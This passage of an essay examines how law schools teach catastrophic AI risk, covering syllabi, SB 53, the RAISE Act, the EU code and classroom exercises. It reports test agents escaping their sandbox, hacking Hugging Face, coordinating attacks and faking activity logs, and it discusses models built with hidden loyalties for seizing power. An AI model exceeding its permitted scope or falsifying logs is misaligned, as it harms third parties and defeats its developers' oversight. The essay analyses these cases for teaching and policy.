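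The runaway threat is harder to fit into these areas. Surveillance law is mostly about watching people. Emergency powers depend on somebody being able to carry out the order, which may no longer be possible under loss of control. They would be more useful earlier, for instance if officials wanted to shut down a system that had started to evade its developer's controls.

A government that acquires surveillance and emergency powers to prevent a catastrophe could also concentrate power by using them to weaken the courts or its opponents. Lessig does not list this among his threats, but he wanted students to look for laws that would not violate free speech and other protections.

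Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, helped teach several classes, and every class had guest speakers. Jonathan Zittrain, another Harvard law professor, helped plan the course. Harvard Law Today doesn't describe the assignments, so a coder would have to mark graded work as unclear.

#### What two students said

Sophia Heimowitz, who knew relatively little about AI before the course, said she left with a better idea of how it works, which laws already apply and where there may be serious gaps. She became especially interested in forgeries that people can't tell from the real thing, and in how to protect trust in institutions. She also concluded that the AI problem was "very disparate and diverse". Rivka Kosowsky said the course was a chance to learn about a fast-changing field, and she doubted that she and her classmates could avoid working on AI in their careers.

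Neither of them mentions biological weapons or runaway AI in the article. Forgery already happens, so at least one student left a course on catastrophe interested in a present-day harm. That is a small point in favour of such courses, but the law school chose which students to quote and had reason to choose satisfied ones. The Berkman Klein Center's *‘We don’t know what the risks are’* (2026), a notice from a Harvard research centre that Zittrain co-founded, publicised the same article and added no independent assessment of the course.

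### A research agenda and a course by one of its authors

*Open Questions in Law and AI Safety* (Arbel, Copus and colleagues, 2024), written by eight law professors and researchers including Frazier, makes the fullest scholarly case for teaching this subject. It followed an August 2023 meeting of more than 20 legal scholars, policy experts and AI safety specialists at the Center for AI Safety, which had published the statement on extinction three months earlier. The paper sets out what the group agreed on and lists 64 questions for research.

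They argue that lawyers already understand a central problem in AI safety. They write that alignment is a version of the principal-agent problem, in which one party acts for another but may have different goals. Corporate law deals with this when managers act for shareholders, and contract law does when the parties to an agreement can't anticipate every situation. Lawyers are also used to choosing between rules that apply before a harm and liability that applies after it.

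The comparison has limits. A manager who cheats shareholders may fear prison or the loss of a bonus, but nobody knows whether a comparable threat would influence an AI system. Arbel and colleagues ask, without answering, whether some autonomous systems should themselves be liable, as corporations are.

Many of their questions would fit easily into ordinary law courses. If the government shut down a dangerous model in an emergency, would it have to compensate the owner for taking private property? Would AI companies break antitrust law by agreeing to pause development? Does limited liability encourage companies to release dangerous systems? The questions cover 11 areas of law, including tax and environmental law, so a professor could teach one without offering a whole course on AI.

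Peter Salib, another of the eight, teaches at the University of Houston and assigns the agenda to his students. Although he helped write the case for AI safety law, he does not put catastrophic risk first in his own course. His sample syllabus for autumn 2026, *Law and Artificial Intelligence* (Salib, 2026), gives six of 23 meetings (26%) to "AI catastrophe". These follow eight meetings on policing, discrimination, generated content, and AI at work, which mostly concern present-day harms.

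The six meetings are still serious policy teaching. Students read about chemical, biological and cyber risks, then about military AI and misalignment. The last three meetings cover law, including negligence, strict liability, treaties and export controls. Salib also shows the scene from *Terminator 2* in which Skynet destroys the world. Houston's other AI course, which includes the "Skynet Smiles" unit, runs in the same term, so which one a student chooses matters more than any university-wide change since 2023.

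Some of Salib's legal readings need updating. The sample syllabus includes an article on the pros and cons of SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, but nothing on SB 53. Salib warns students that he may change the readings.

### Why start with catastrophe?

Frazier and Lessig put the size of the possible harm first. Frazier writes in the template that AI poses "substantial, potentially existential risks", and Lessig wants to keep people from losing control of the technology or using it in catastrophic ways. If an event could kill millions of people, even a small chance of it may deserve more attention than a common but limited harm. This is a good reason to teach the subject somewhere, but it doesn't establish that lawyers can do much about the risk or that the subject needs a whole course.

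They also argue that law takes time to develop. Harvard Law Today illustrates this with the Morris worm of 1988, a self-copying program that a Cornell doctoral student released as an experiment. It infected an estimated 10% of the computers then connected to the internet, and many people recognised the need for organised defences and stronger computer crime laws only afterwards. Society could recover from that mistake and write better rules. The argument for acting earlier with AI is that the first serious accident might be much worse.

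Frazier uses adoption figures to make a similar point. By his account, the telephone took nearly 70 years to reach 30% of the American public, television 25 years and mobile phones fewer than ten, all far longer than ChatGPT took to reach 100 million users. These figures aren't directly comparable, because 100 million people is little more than 1% of the world's population. They also measure how fast a product spreads, not how dangerous it is. Rapid adoption is a better argument for hurrying with rules on privacy or consumer protection. For catastrophic risk, the speed at which models gain dangerous abilities matters more, since a single user with a dangerous model might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

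Zittrain's reason is that many of the hardest questions "aren't owned by anyone right now", including how risky a course of development is and who should bear risks that can affect everyone. AI companies know most about their own models, but Kolt, who also helped write the research agenda, argues that competition pushes them to build more capable systems whatever the consequences. He adds that they are unlikely to bear the full social cost of the harms they create. Law schools can train people to work out which regulator should decide these questions.

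Finally, these instructors think too few lawyers understand the subject. Arbel, Tokson and Lin wrote in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that computer scientists and technologists had dominated the debate on regulating AI as a technology, and that legal scholarship had "thus far offered little". Frazier worried that companies were attracting many of the best technical and legal minds while no comparable community existed to write the rules. He told VentureBeat that lawyers needed some technical background "to at least fake it till you make it" in discussions of AI governance.

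Nobody in this group says how many such lawyers governments or companies need, and their own research and courses would benefit if others accepted the argument. Still, the problem they describe seems to have been real at the time. George Mason's 2024 syllabus, for example, relied heavily on declarations and voluntary promises for its classes on frontier AI. More scholarship has appeared since then, partly through their own work, so an instructor in 2026 would need to check whether the 2024 complaint still holds before repeating it.

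### Objections and replies

Published complaints from students in these courses are hard to find, and faculty who prefer other subjects usually teach those subjects instead of publishing criticism. Most of the objections below are therefore based on the course materials. The argument that focusing on catastrophic risk takes attention from people AI already harms is separate, because it would apply even to a course with excellent readings and assignments.

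#### The premises are speculative

Some professors want students to stay close to existing technology. In *AI and Law Syllabus*, Bambauer (2024) told Florida students choosing a topic for their final memo "no sci fi, please!" Some topics in catastrophic risk would probably meet her rule, but a student who wanted to write about superintelligence might reasonably have chosen a different topic.

Frazier acknowledges uncertainty in parts of his template. He writes that nobody knows when, how or why the risks will emerge, and he asks students why safety concerns might be "overblown" as well as underappreciated. Other questions assume that a threat is existential. In H2O's *Threat 2*, he asks whether disinformation is an existential risk, but then asks *how* AI makes cyberattacks into one. H2O's *Threat 3* similarly has students explain how AI's disruption of the international order "pose[s] an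 existential threat". Asking "whether" instead of "how" would let students who disagree answer the question without first having to reject its premise.

Salib handles uncertainty better. He assigns forecasts of existential risk and a large survey of AI researchers, so students can see what experts expect and how much they disagree. He also has students argue positions they may not hold.

The objection that catastrophic risk is speculative is weaker now than when Frazier wrote the template. Some of what an instructor could only describe as a scenario in 2023, such as AI agents violating their instructions, now has documented early examples, though extinction remains a prediction. An instructor can tell students which of the predicted developments have happened and which have not, but neither the template nor the description of the Harvard course shows instructors doing this systematically.

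#### There is little case law

Frazier concedes this objection in advance, telling students that his is "not a doctrinal course". His three sections on threats include one court decision, *McDonald v. Lawson*, about a California law against doctors spreading COVID-19 misinformation. Students use it to predict whether a law against AI disinformation would survive a First Amendment challenge. It is a good exercise, but it has nothing to do with loss of control. Salib's six meetings on catastrophe include no court decisions, although he assigns a Supreme Court case in his classes on discrimination.

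Lessig and Goldsmith's course suggests a reply. Judges may never have ruled on a runaway AI system, but there is plenty of law on surveillance and emergency powers, and students can test whether it would work in such a case. Students could likewise use existing property cases to answer the research agenda's question about compensation for a shutdown.

Instructors who want current material now have more to choose from. Just Security's *Artificial Intelligence, Emerging Technology, and National Security* (2026) collects articles on military AI, autonomous weapons, cyber strategy and competition between great powers for use in syllabi. The articles are mostly commentary, so they suit a seminar better than a course with a traditional exam. The syllabus of ILINA, an African programme on AI safety, draws on policies, voluntary commitments, standards and laws from the previous two or three years.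 Participants also discuss what fairness requires in AI safety, a question usually associated with courses on present-day harms.

#### Teaching and recruitment are mixed

Besides educating students, Frazier wanted his template to produce more early-career professionals who are "interested in AI safety and eager to work in the space", more legal scholarship on the subject and a network of professors to teach it. People who work on AI risk call this field-building. An instructor with this goal might treat agreement as success, and students who remain unconvinced might learn less or feel out of place.

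Frazier developed the syllabus during a fellowship with the institute formerly called the Legal Priorities Project. VentureBeat reports that this institute and the Center for AI Safety provided feedback and support. The Center for AI Safety also hosted the workshop behind the research agenda and was interested in giving legal scholars technical help, including computing power. Both organisations exist partly to get more people working on these risks, but none of this shows that they dictated what Frazier wrote.

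The grading rules are a better test of whether recruitment has affected teaching. Frazier grades students on research, clear writing and rigorous analysis, not on whether they believe AI is dangerous. But the main project requires every student to identify a risk and make at least one original proposal to reduce it. A student who concluded that existing law was adequate, or that a new rule would do more harm than good, would have trouble meeting the requirements for 60% of the grade. An instructor could fix this by accepting a well-argued memo against regulation.

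Defenders can point out that professional schools routinely recruit for fields. A compliance course prepares students for company jobs, and its designers hope that some will take them. Outside ties are not limited to people worried about catastrophe, either. Daily Journal's *Kevin Frazier* now lists him as a senior fellow at the Abundance Institute, and his Texas programme connects students with start-ups that have an interest in light regulation. All of these instructors should be held to the same standard of disclosing such ties and letting students argue for any conclusion.

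Frazier's career is some evidence against the strongest version of the worry. He had support from organisations focused on extreme risk, helped found a field and still came to emphasise innovation within about two years, so the support doesn't seem to have fixed his opinions. But his students were less independent of him than he was of his supporters, so his case is weak evidence about how they were affected.

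#### The same people appear on many reading lists

Frazier told VentureBeat that he wanted more people to join in AI policy because it had involved "a pretty exclusive group of folks". He described a Tanzanian member of parliament who had urged scholars to seek participation from the global south.

His readings on the control problem come largely from another small group. Of the 15 required texts, two are by Dan Hendrycks, a founder of the Center for AI Safety, and two were co-written by Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive. Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the Basic AI X-Risk Case* is only recommended. In a note in the template, a reviewer suggests requiring it in place of a weaker article, but the list is unchanged in the final version. In the section on disinformation, a note on another optional article proposes a class conversation about scepticism and "how to possibly combat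 it". Many experts are sceptical about superintelligence, and a class should be able to consider whether they are right.

The readings in the section on institutions are more varied. They include papers from the European Parliament and the Council of Europe, and an article that tries to debunk the idea of an AI arms race. The template's readings are therefore too narrow only in the part on loss of control, where students most need to hear from people who disagree.

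Salib's syllabus has a similar pattern. Four of the seven readings for the two meetings on whether existing law can make AI safe are by Salib or his co-authors on the research agenda. Professors in every field assign their own work, and few legal scholars had written about these questions when he chose the texts. Still, a student could finish both classes without realising how many of the authors had worked together. At Harvard, Heimowitz praised the variety of perspectives among the students, instructors and guests. Harvard Law Today names only Sullivan among the visitors, so outsiders can't tell whether that variety included anyone who thinks the worry about runaway AI is mistaken.

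## Turning loss of control, weapons uplift and power concentration into class problems

Students need five things to work on a catastrophic risk as a policy problem: a causal path from someone's decision to the harm, an actor with duties along that path, a legal instrument, evidence, and a decision to make. They can't tell where a rule would help without a causal path, and if they have no decision to make, they will probably spend the class discussing how worried to be. A class on biased hiring software has all five almost automatically, because there is an employer, a civil rights statute, a set of rejected applicants and a remedy to choose. For catastrophic risks, the instructor has to supply some of them.

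### What the laws on frontier AI cover

California's SB 53, enacted on 29 September 2025, is a good first text because it is short and defines its terms. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. In the copy published as AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), "catastrophic risk" means a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on such a model, or use of it, will "materially contribute" to one of two outcomes: death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

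- gives "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evades the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government, harm to which the model did not materially contribute, and information that people can find elsewhere in much the same form.

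Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing these risks and follow it. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any risk assessments of models they use internally, normally every three months. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill's approach "very light-touch".

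New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was stricter when the legislature passed it in June 2025. That version would have banned the release of frontier models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to the Future of Privacy Forum (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that legislators would amend it. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the compromise replaced much of the text with California's but kept several of New York's provisions, including a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026. The New York State Senate text repeals the original article and substitutes a new one, so a class should not use the 2025 version as current law. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026)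 gives 1 January 2027 as the start of enforcement. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with New York's and California's.

In the European Union, the AI Act sets binding duties for providers of general-purpose models, and a code of practice gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply. The European AI Office published the final code on 10 July 2025, as Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025) explains. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Act set August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could impose fines for breaking them. The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) is only for providers of models with "systemic risk". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four risks that these providers must always assess:

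- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- loss of control, which the code describes as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

Unlike SB 53, the code does not require a minimum number of deaths or amount of damage before one of these risks counts.

### Loss of control: the intrusion into Hugging Face

In summer 2026, OpenAI ran an internal test of how well its models could hack. KQED reported that the company had told the models to hack but not to leave the test environment or break into another company's servers. But according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, the AI agents used a software flaw to reach the internet and then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents found a message board where agents were leaving each other notes, and 700 joined the attack.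 Some faked parts of their activity logs. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without OpenAI's help.

An instructor can leave out the flaw and the method of attack, because the legal questions don't depend on them. The motive merits brief discussion because accounts of it differ. Mission Local describes the aim as essentially to steal the test answers, but the evaluator METR, which investigated the incident in August 2026, found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

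This was not loss of control under the strict definition used by Bengio and colleagues, because people stopped the agents within days and with bearable losses. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, uses the term more loosely. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026), relaying reports from the Guardian and the BBC, says he called the attack one of 80 known incidents involving "loss of control". *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (Katz, 2026) describes the same allegation as more than 80 escapes from containment. That total would include an escape that staff ended in an afternoon, so students should agree on a definition before they argue about whether the problem is common.

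The case does supply a causal path, and much of it consists of ordinary human decisions. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, Klonick (2026) objected to the story that an AI "went rogue" and argued that self-serving hype leads regulators to the wrong fixes. If she is right, the useful questions for a class are who built the test environment, who was watching it and who decided to keep going.

There is little evidence on those questions. OpenAI let outside investigators study only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how the company responded. An instructor can give students the investigators' findings, the state's allegations and OpenAI's statements as separate documents, and ask them to mark which facts are supported by only one document.

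#### Who is liable?

Bonta announced an investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued the company on 16 November in San Francisco Superior Court. He reportedly alleges public nuisance and violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law, and wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and impose civil penalties.

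A public nuisance is, roughly, an unreasonable interference with a right that the general public shares, such as using a road or breathing clean air. The state therefore has to explain what the public lost when agents broke into a company's servers. The California Attorney General's Office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) suggests one answer, that people should not have to bear the cost of protecting themselves from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments". Students can test whether this argument is too broad, since if the cost of self-protection is enough, almost any company with poor computer security might be a public nuisance.

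The unfair competition claim is easier to teach alongside consumer law. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state accuses the company of making deceptive claims about safety. Deception is a familiar kind of wrong, and students can find the allegedly deceptive statement, ask who relied on it and compare it with what the company knew.

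The two sides also disagree about foreseeability. According to eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, the developers had not anticipated that the models would leave their test environment. The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" on the grounds, quoted in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state doesn't have to show that anyone predicted this particular attack if it can show that a careful developer would have guarded against escapes in general. A student arguing for OpenAI would want to define the foreseeable event as narrowly as possible.

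Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, reports OpenAI's reply that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed incidents in which their systems got into other organisations' computers. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying radios that would have warned them of a storm, even though most of the industry didn't carry them either. Common practice may show that a precaution is difficult, but it doesn't prove that leaving it out was reasonable.

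Criminal law fits the case less well. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, points out that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, describes lawmakers and experts debating whether to use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (the main federal hacking law) or Federal Trade Commission rules, or to write something new. The law firm Mishcon de Reya sees a similar possible gap in Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, which may not cover someone who negligently or recklessly releases a system that causes harm. A good exercise is to draft that offence without making criminals of ordinary security researchers.

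#### When the damage exceeds the firm's assets

Liability can make developers careful only if they expect to pay for the harm they cause. For a very large accident they can't, because no firm can pay more than it owns:

expected liability = chance of the accident × the damage or the firm's assets, whichever is smaller

Suppose a developer with $20 billion in assets releases a model that has a 1% chance of causing a $200 billion disaster. The expected harm is $2 billion, but the developer's expected liability is 1% of $20 billion, or $200 million. A safety measure that costs $500 million would halve the chance of disaster. It would reduce expected harm by $1 billion but save the developer only $100 million in expected liability. If the developer cares only about money, it will not take the measure.

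The law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that courts address this problem by collecting the missing amount earlier, through punitive damages for smaller accidents that come from the same kind of risk and that the developer can afford to pay for. In the example, the missing amount is $1.8 billion. If there is a 20% chance of a smaller accident, the award has to be $1.8 billion ÷ 20%, or $9 billion. Harvard Law School lists a talk by Weil on tort law and catastrophic AI risk in the speaker series for its frontier AI course.

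| | Without the safety measure | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of disaster | 1% | 0.5% |
| Expected harm from disaster | $2 billion | $1 billion |
| Expected liability for disaster | $200 million | $100 million |
| Chance of smaller accident | 20% | 10% |
| Expected punitive damages | $1.8 billion | $900 million |

If the measure halves the chance of both kinds of accident, it now saves the developer $1 billion, exactly what society gains, so it is worth $500 million. (The example ignores the ordinary damages for the smaller accident, and the fact that a firm that has paid $9 billion has less left for a disaster.)

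The proposal works only if a smaller accident comes first. If the chance of that accident is only 5%, the award has to be $36 billion, more than the developer owns. If the first serious accident is the disaster itself, there is no earlier case in which a court could award the damages. Someone also has to sue. Hugging Face looks like the victim of the sort of near miss Weil has in mind, but its chief executive, Clement Delangue, said the company would not take legal action "at this time". California did sue, but for civil penalties rather than damages.

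Weil's proposal also faces legal obstacles. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the US Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the actual damages would be constitutional. If the smaller accident did $100 million of damage, the award in the example is 90 times that amount. A student defending Weil could cite *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), where the Court considered the harm that might have happened and upheld a much higher ratio. Weil also favours compulsory insurance, which would increase the money available to pay victims.

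#### Did OpenAI have to report it?

At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. Students can check his answer against the law, which recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident":

1. Someone gets at a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
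2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour.

The first three are easy to rule out, since nobody has reported deaths, injuries or damage close to $1 billion. The fourth is more debatable. Some agents faked their activity logs, which looks like deceiving the developer. They did so during an evaluation, but it was meant to measure hacking, so a student could argue that it was not "designed to elicit" false logs. Snow's side could reply that faked logs in a test don't show a material increase in the risk of mass death. The question is a good exercise in reading a statute because both sides can rely on the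 text.

A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the state. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Under the EU code, the deadline is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and two for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, according to the law firm BCLP. Cameron's *The five-day gap* describes how Hugging Face spent five days in July believing that criminals were attacking it, until OpenAI said the models were its own. A 15-day limit would not have shortened that period. Students also have to decide what counts as "discovering" the incident. OpenAI was very late if it means noticing the irregular activity in May, but fairly prompt if it means connecting its agents to the attack.

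A lower threshold would bring in more reports, and most of them might be trivial. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to collect a report on each security breach at an AI firm. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. That bill, which was vetoed, would also have required outside audits and a way to shut models down. OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047, but in August 2026 the company asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

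Students can use that request to practise legislative drafting. They could reword the definition to cover any unauthorised entry into another organisation's systems, whether or not anyone is hurt, or they could concentrate on what happens inside companies before an incident. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, suggested in Fortune (2026) that developers run their usual pre-release tests on their best internal models every quarter, and pointed to the resident examiners that regulators place inside banks. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, explains why legislators find the choice hard. Acting too early may entrench rules that don't work, and waiting may expose the public to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence for better rules, but it can't do that if the most informative incidents fall below its threshold.

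The case can also teach students to read official statements carefully. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, says that OpenAI "released" an experimental model, while other accounts describe an internal test. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it makes a new model available to others, so a student who took "released" literally would apply the wrong duty.

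#### Who could have ordered a shutdown?

In early November 2026, scholars at Harvard Law School's Rappaport Forum discussed what the attack revealed about how government should respond. The title of the Harvard Law Today article, *When AI goes rogue, who should keep it in check?* (2026), could serve as an exam question. California sued less than two weeks after the forum, so a class discussing the question now can add the possible answer that a state attorney general should keep AI in check through the courts.

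Lawsuits are slow, though, and an autonomous agent can generate more than 17,000 attack events over a weekend, according to a warning to companies that Mondaq published. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services receive reports but not order a developer to turn a model off. Such a power would not have helped during the five days in July, because nobody outside OpenAI knew whose models were responsible. An official could have ordered every frontier developer to stop its tests, but that would have been a drastic step on very little evidence.

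An instructor can turn this into a timed exercise. Students play a governor's legal team on the second day of the attack, when they know only that an AI agent is inside a company's systems and that the company thinks it has contained the intrusion. They have 30 minutes to decide whether to issue an order, to whom and under what law, and to work out how a developer could challenge it. The instructor then announces that the agent has appeared in a hospital network. Teams that asked for more information in the first round now have to act without it. The class can then compare what each team wishes the law had already provided. Students who take the federal side should also read President Trump's June 2026 executive order on frontier models.

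### Weapons uplift: deciding without the dangerous details

Weapons uplift begins with a person who wants to cause mass harm. A model gives this person help that other sources would not. The person must then obtain materials, make the weapon and use it, and may fail at any stage. An instructor can outline this path without explaining the technical steps, then ask students where the law could interrupt it. Developers have duties at the start, suppliers of materials in the middle, and police and intelligence agencies throughout.

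Rules on safety evaluations apply to the developer. The EU code requires developers to send a report to the AI Office before a model goes on the market. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they set and assess thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and to publish summaries of the results when they release a new model, but it lets them choose their own thresholds. Students can debate whether the state should set the thresholds instead, given that the developer knows the model best and also has the most to gain from releasing it.

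The exclusion for publicly accessible information is also worth reading closely because it builds the idea of uplift into the statute. A model that repeats what is already in a library adds no catastrophic risk in the legal sense. The exclusion is less clear when each fact is public but the model finds, selects and organises them. A developer could argue that the information was available "in a substantially similar form", and a regulator could answer that the organised version existed nowhere else.

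Export controls restrict what companies may send abroad, and sometimes what they may share with foreign nationals at home. For AI, governments mainly use them to limit access to advanced chips, which affects who can train powerful models. They do little to stop someone inside the country from misusing a chatbot. US export rules also generally don't cover information that anyone can freely obtain, so they can do little about a model once its developer has published the weights. Students could advise the Commerce Department on whether to restrict a model's weights before its developer decides to publish them, and address the free speech objections.

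Criminal law mostly applies to the user. Federal law already makes it a crime to develop or possess biological and chemical weapons, so prosecutors don't need an AI statute to charge someone who uses a model to make one. The developer is harder to prosecute. Under one federal law, it is a crime to teach someone to make a weapon of mass destruction if the teacher intends it to be used for violence or knows that the learner intends to use it that way. A company whose model answers millions of people usually has neither the intent nor the knowledge. If its staff had read a user's messages and let the conversation continue, a prosecutor might have a case. Students can discuss how this affects a company's incentive to read users' conversations.

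#### Uncertain evidence

The evidence on uplift is mixed, and an instructor can build an exercise around that. Students could receive a one-page summary of an invented trial in which 40 volunteers attempted a harmless stand-in for laboratory work, half with an AI model and half with only the internet. Nine of the 20 with the model succeeded, against five of the 20 without it. The difference is 20 percentage points, but with so few people the 95% confidence interval runs from about −9 to +49 points, so the model may have been no help or may have almost tripled the success rate.

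Students then play a regulator with four choices: allow release, allow it with safeguards, delay it for a larger trial, or block it. They must explain what harm each choice would do if it proved wrong, and what result from a larger trial would change their minds. They can't just answer that the evidence is uncertain, since a regulator who does nothing has allowed the release. In 2025 three developers faced this choice with their own models and released them with extra safeguards. A class can discuss whether a state could lawfully have required those safeguards.

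The summary doesn't need to name an organism, a material or a procedure, and the instructor should keep such details out of memos and guest talks too. The instructor should also tell students not to try to extract dangerous answers from real models. If someone offers a technical detail in discussion, the instructor can replace it with "step 3" and carry on.

Some students will reasonably object that they can't judge evidence they aren't allowed to see, but officials often have to. Judges rule on classified material from summaries, and legislators vote on weapons programmes without learning how the weapons work. Students can ask for details that help an outsider judge a summary, such as the sample size, who paid for the trial, how closely the stand-in task resembled the real one, and whether an independent expert saw the full results. They may conclude that the summary is too thin to support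 release, which is a legitimate answer if they accept the consequences of delay.

### Power concentration: markets and constitutions

Instructors can teach power concentration as an antitrust problem or a constitutional one. In the antitrust form, a company gains control of something its rivals need, such as computing power, and uses it to exclude them. The legal tools are merger review and monopoly law, the evidence includes prices, contracts and market shares, and the decision is what remedy to impose. Law schools have taught this kind of problem for more than a century, which is probably why Stanford's course mainly covers power concentration this way.

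In the constitutional form, a president, a general or the head of a company uses AI to escape the people and institutions that can say no. The fullest account is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation. They note that anyone seizing power has needed many other people to cooperate, above all soldiers and officials. AI that could do those people's work would remove their power to refuse. Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this might happen: leaders might replace staff with AI systems loyal to them personally, someone might build a hidden loyalty into systems that others trust, or a few people might get exclusive access to capabilities, such as planning or hacking, that nobody else could match.

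These risks don't always accompany market power. A government could run a single national AI project without breaking any antitrust law, and its leader might then control the best models in the country. Conversely, a cloud company could overcharge its customers for years without threatening an election. Breaking up a dominant developer might even create smaller firms that are less able to resist a government's demands.

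#### Is it missing from the laws?

| Text | Status in December 2026 | Loss of control | Weapons uplift | Power concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Enforcement starts 1 January 2027 | Probably as in California | Probably as in California | Probably not covered |
| EU code | Final and voluntary | One of the four risks | One of the four risks | Not one of the four |

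SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk omits power concentration. Suppose a government ministry adopts a model that is secretly loyal to the head of the company that made it. The model hasn't evaded its developer's control, and unless people die or the damage passes $1 billion, any resulting takeover isn't a catastrophic risk under the law. The exclusion for lawful federal activity leaves another gap. It would cover a president who lawfully replaced thousands of officials with AI systems, removing people who might later have refused an unlawful order, though it would not protect a coup, which is illegal.

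The EU code leaves more room to cover power concentration. Providers must look for risks beyond the four, and ALLAI (2025) notes that the code's wider list of examples includes harms to democratic processes. A provider would find it hard to argue that helping someone seize power doesn't qualify. Still, the four risks are the only ones every provider must assess. Early drafts of that shorter list also included infringements of fundamental rights, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. Students could draft a fifth risk and decide how a company would test for it.

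This gap helps explain why so few courses teach the constitutional form. An instructor who bases a frontier AI session on the new statutes will find definitions, deadlines and penalties for the other two risks but nothing to assign on this one. But the gap can't be the whole explanation. SB 53 covers loss of control, yet George Mason's 2026 course assigned part of the law without giving loss of control a class. Political caution may also matter, since a class on how a president could use AI to escape the courts might look like a comment on whoever holds the office. Setting the problem in an invented country avoids some of that difficulty.

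#### A class on the constitutional form

*Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952) is a good place to start. President Truman seized the country's steel mills during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do so, and he gave them back. Students can ask what would have happened if he had refused. The answer depends on which orders people such as marshals, officials, soldiers and members of Congress would have chosen to follow. In the Soviet Union in August 1991, a coup failed partly because elite troops would not attack the parliament building where its opponents had gathered.

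Students could draft the contract terms for a defence ministry that wants to buy AI agents to move supplies and pass on orders. They would have to decide whether the agents should refuse clearly illegal orders and who judges what is clearly illegal. They would also need rules on who can change the agents' instructions, how many people must approve a change, and whether a court or a legislative committee can read the logs. Independent auditors might look for hidden loyalties, although nobody can yet reliably prove that a model has none.

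The hardest clause is the one on refusal. If the agents obey every order from the top, the ministry loses the check that reluctant soldiers once provided. If they refuse some orders, whoever trained them, usually a private company, has a kind of veto over an elected government. *Harvard Law Professor Explains the AI Battle Between Tech and Government*, a Harvard Magazine article featuring Jonathan Zittrain, describes technology companies and the federal government already positioning themselves for a battle over control. Students might let the legislature list the orders that the agents must refuse, but they would then have to say what happens when the same party controls the legislature and the ministry.

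## Whether teaching catastrophic risk takes attention from present-day harms

The displacement argument is the claim that focusing on catastrophic risk takes attention away from present-day harms. Critics usually make this argument about public debate, but it also applies to courses, where time is much more limited. An instructor who spends a class on shutdown orders or an invented uplift trial can't spend it on discrimination or privacy.

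### Calo's argument

Ryan Calo made the argument in a 2023 essay for the online magazine Undark, writing as a law professor who specialises in AI. He was responding to the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction. His reasoning has four steps:

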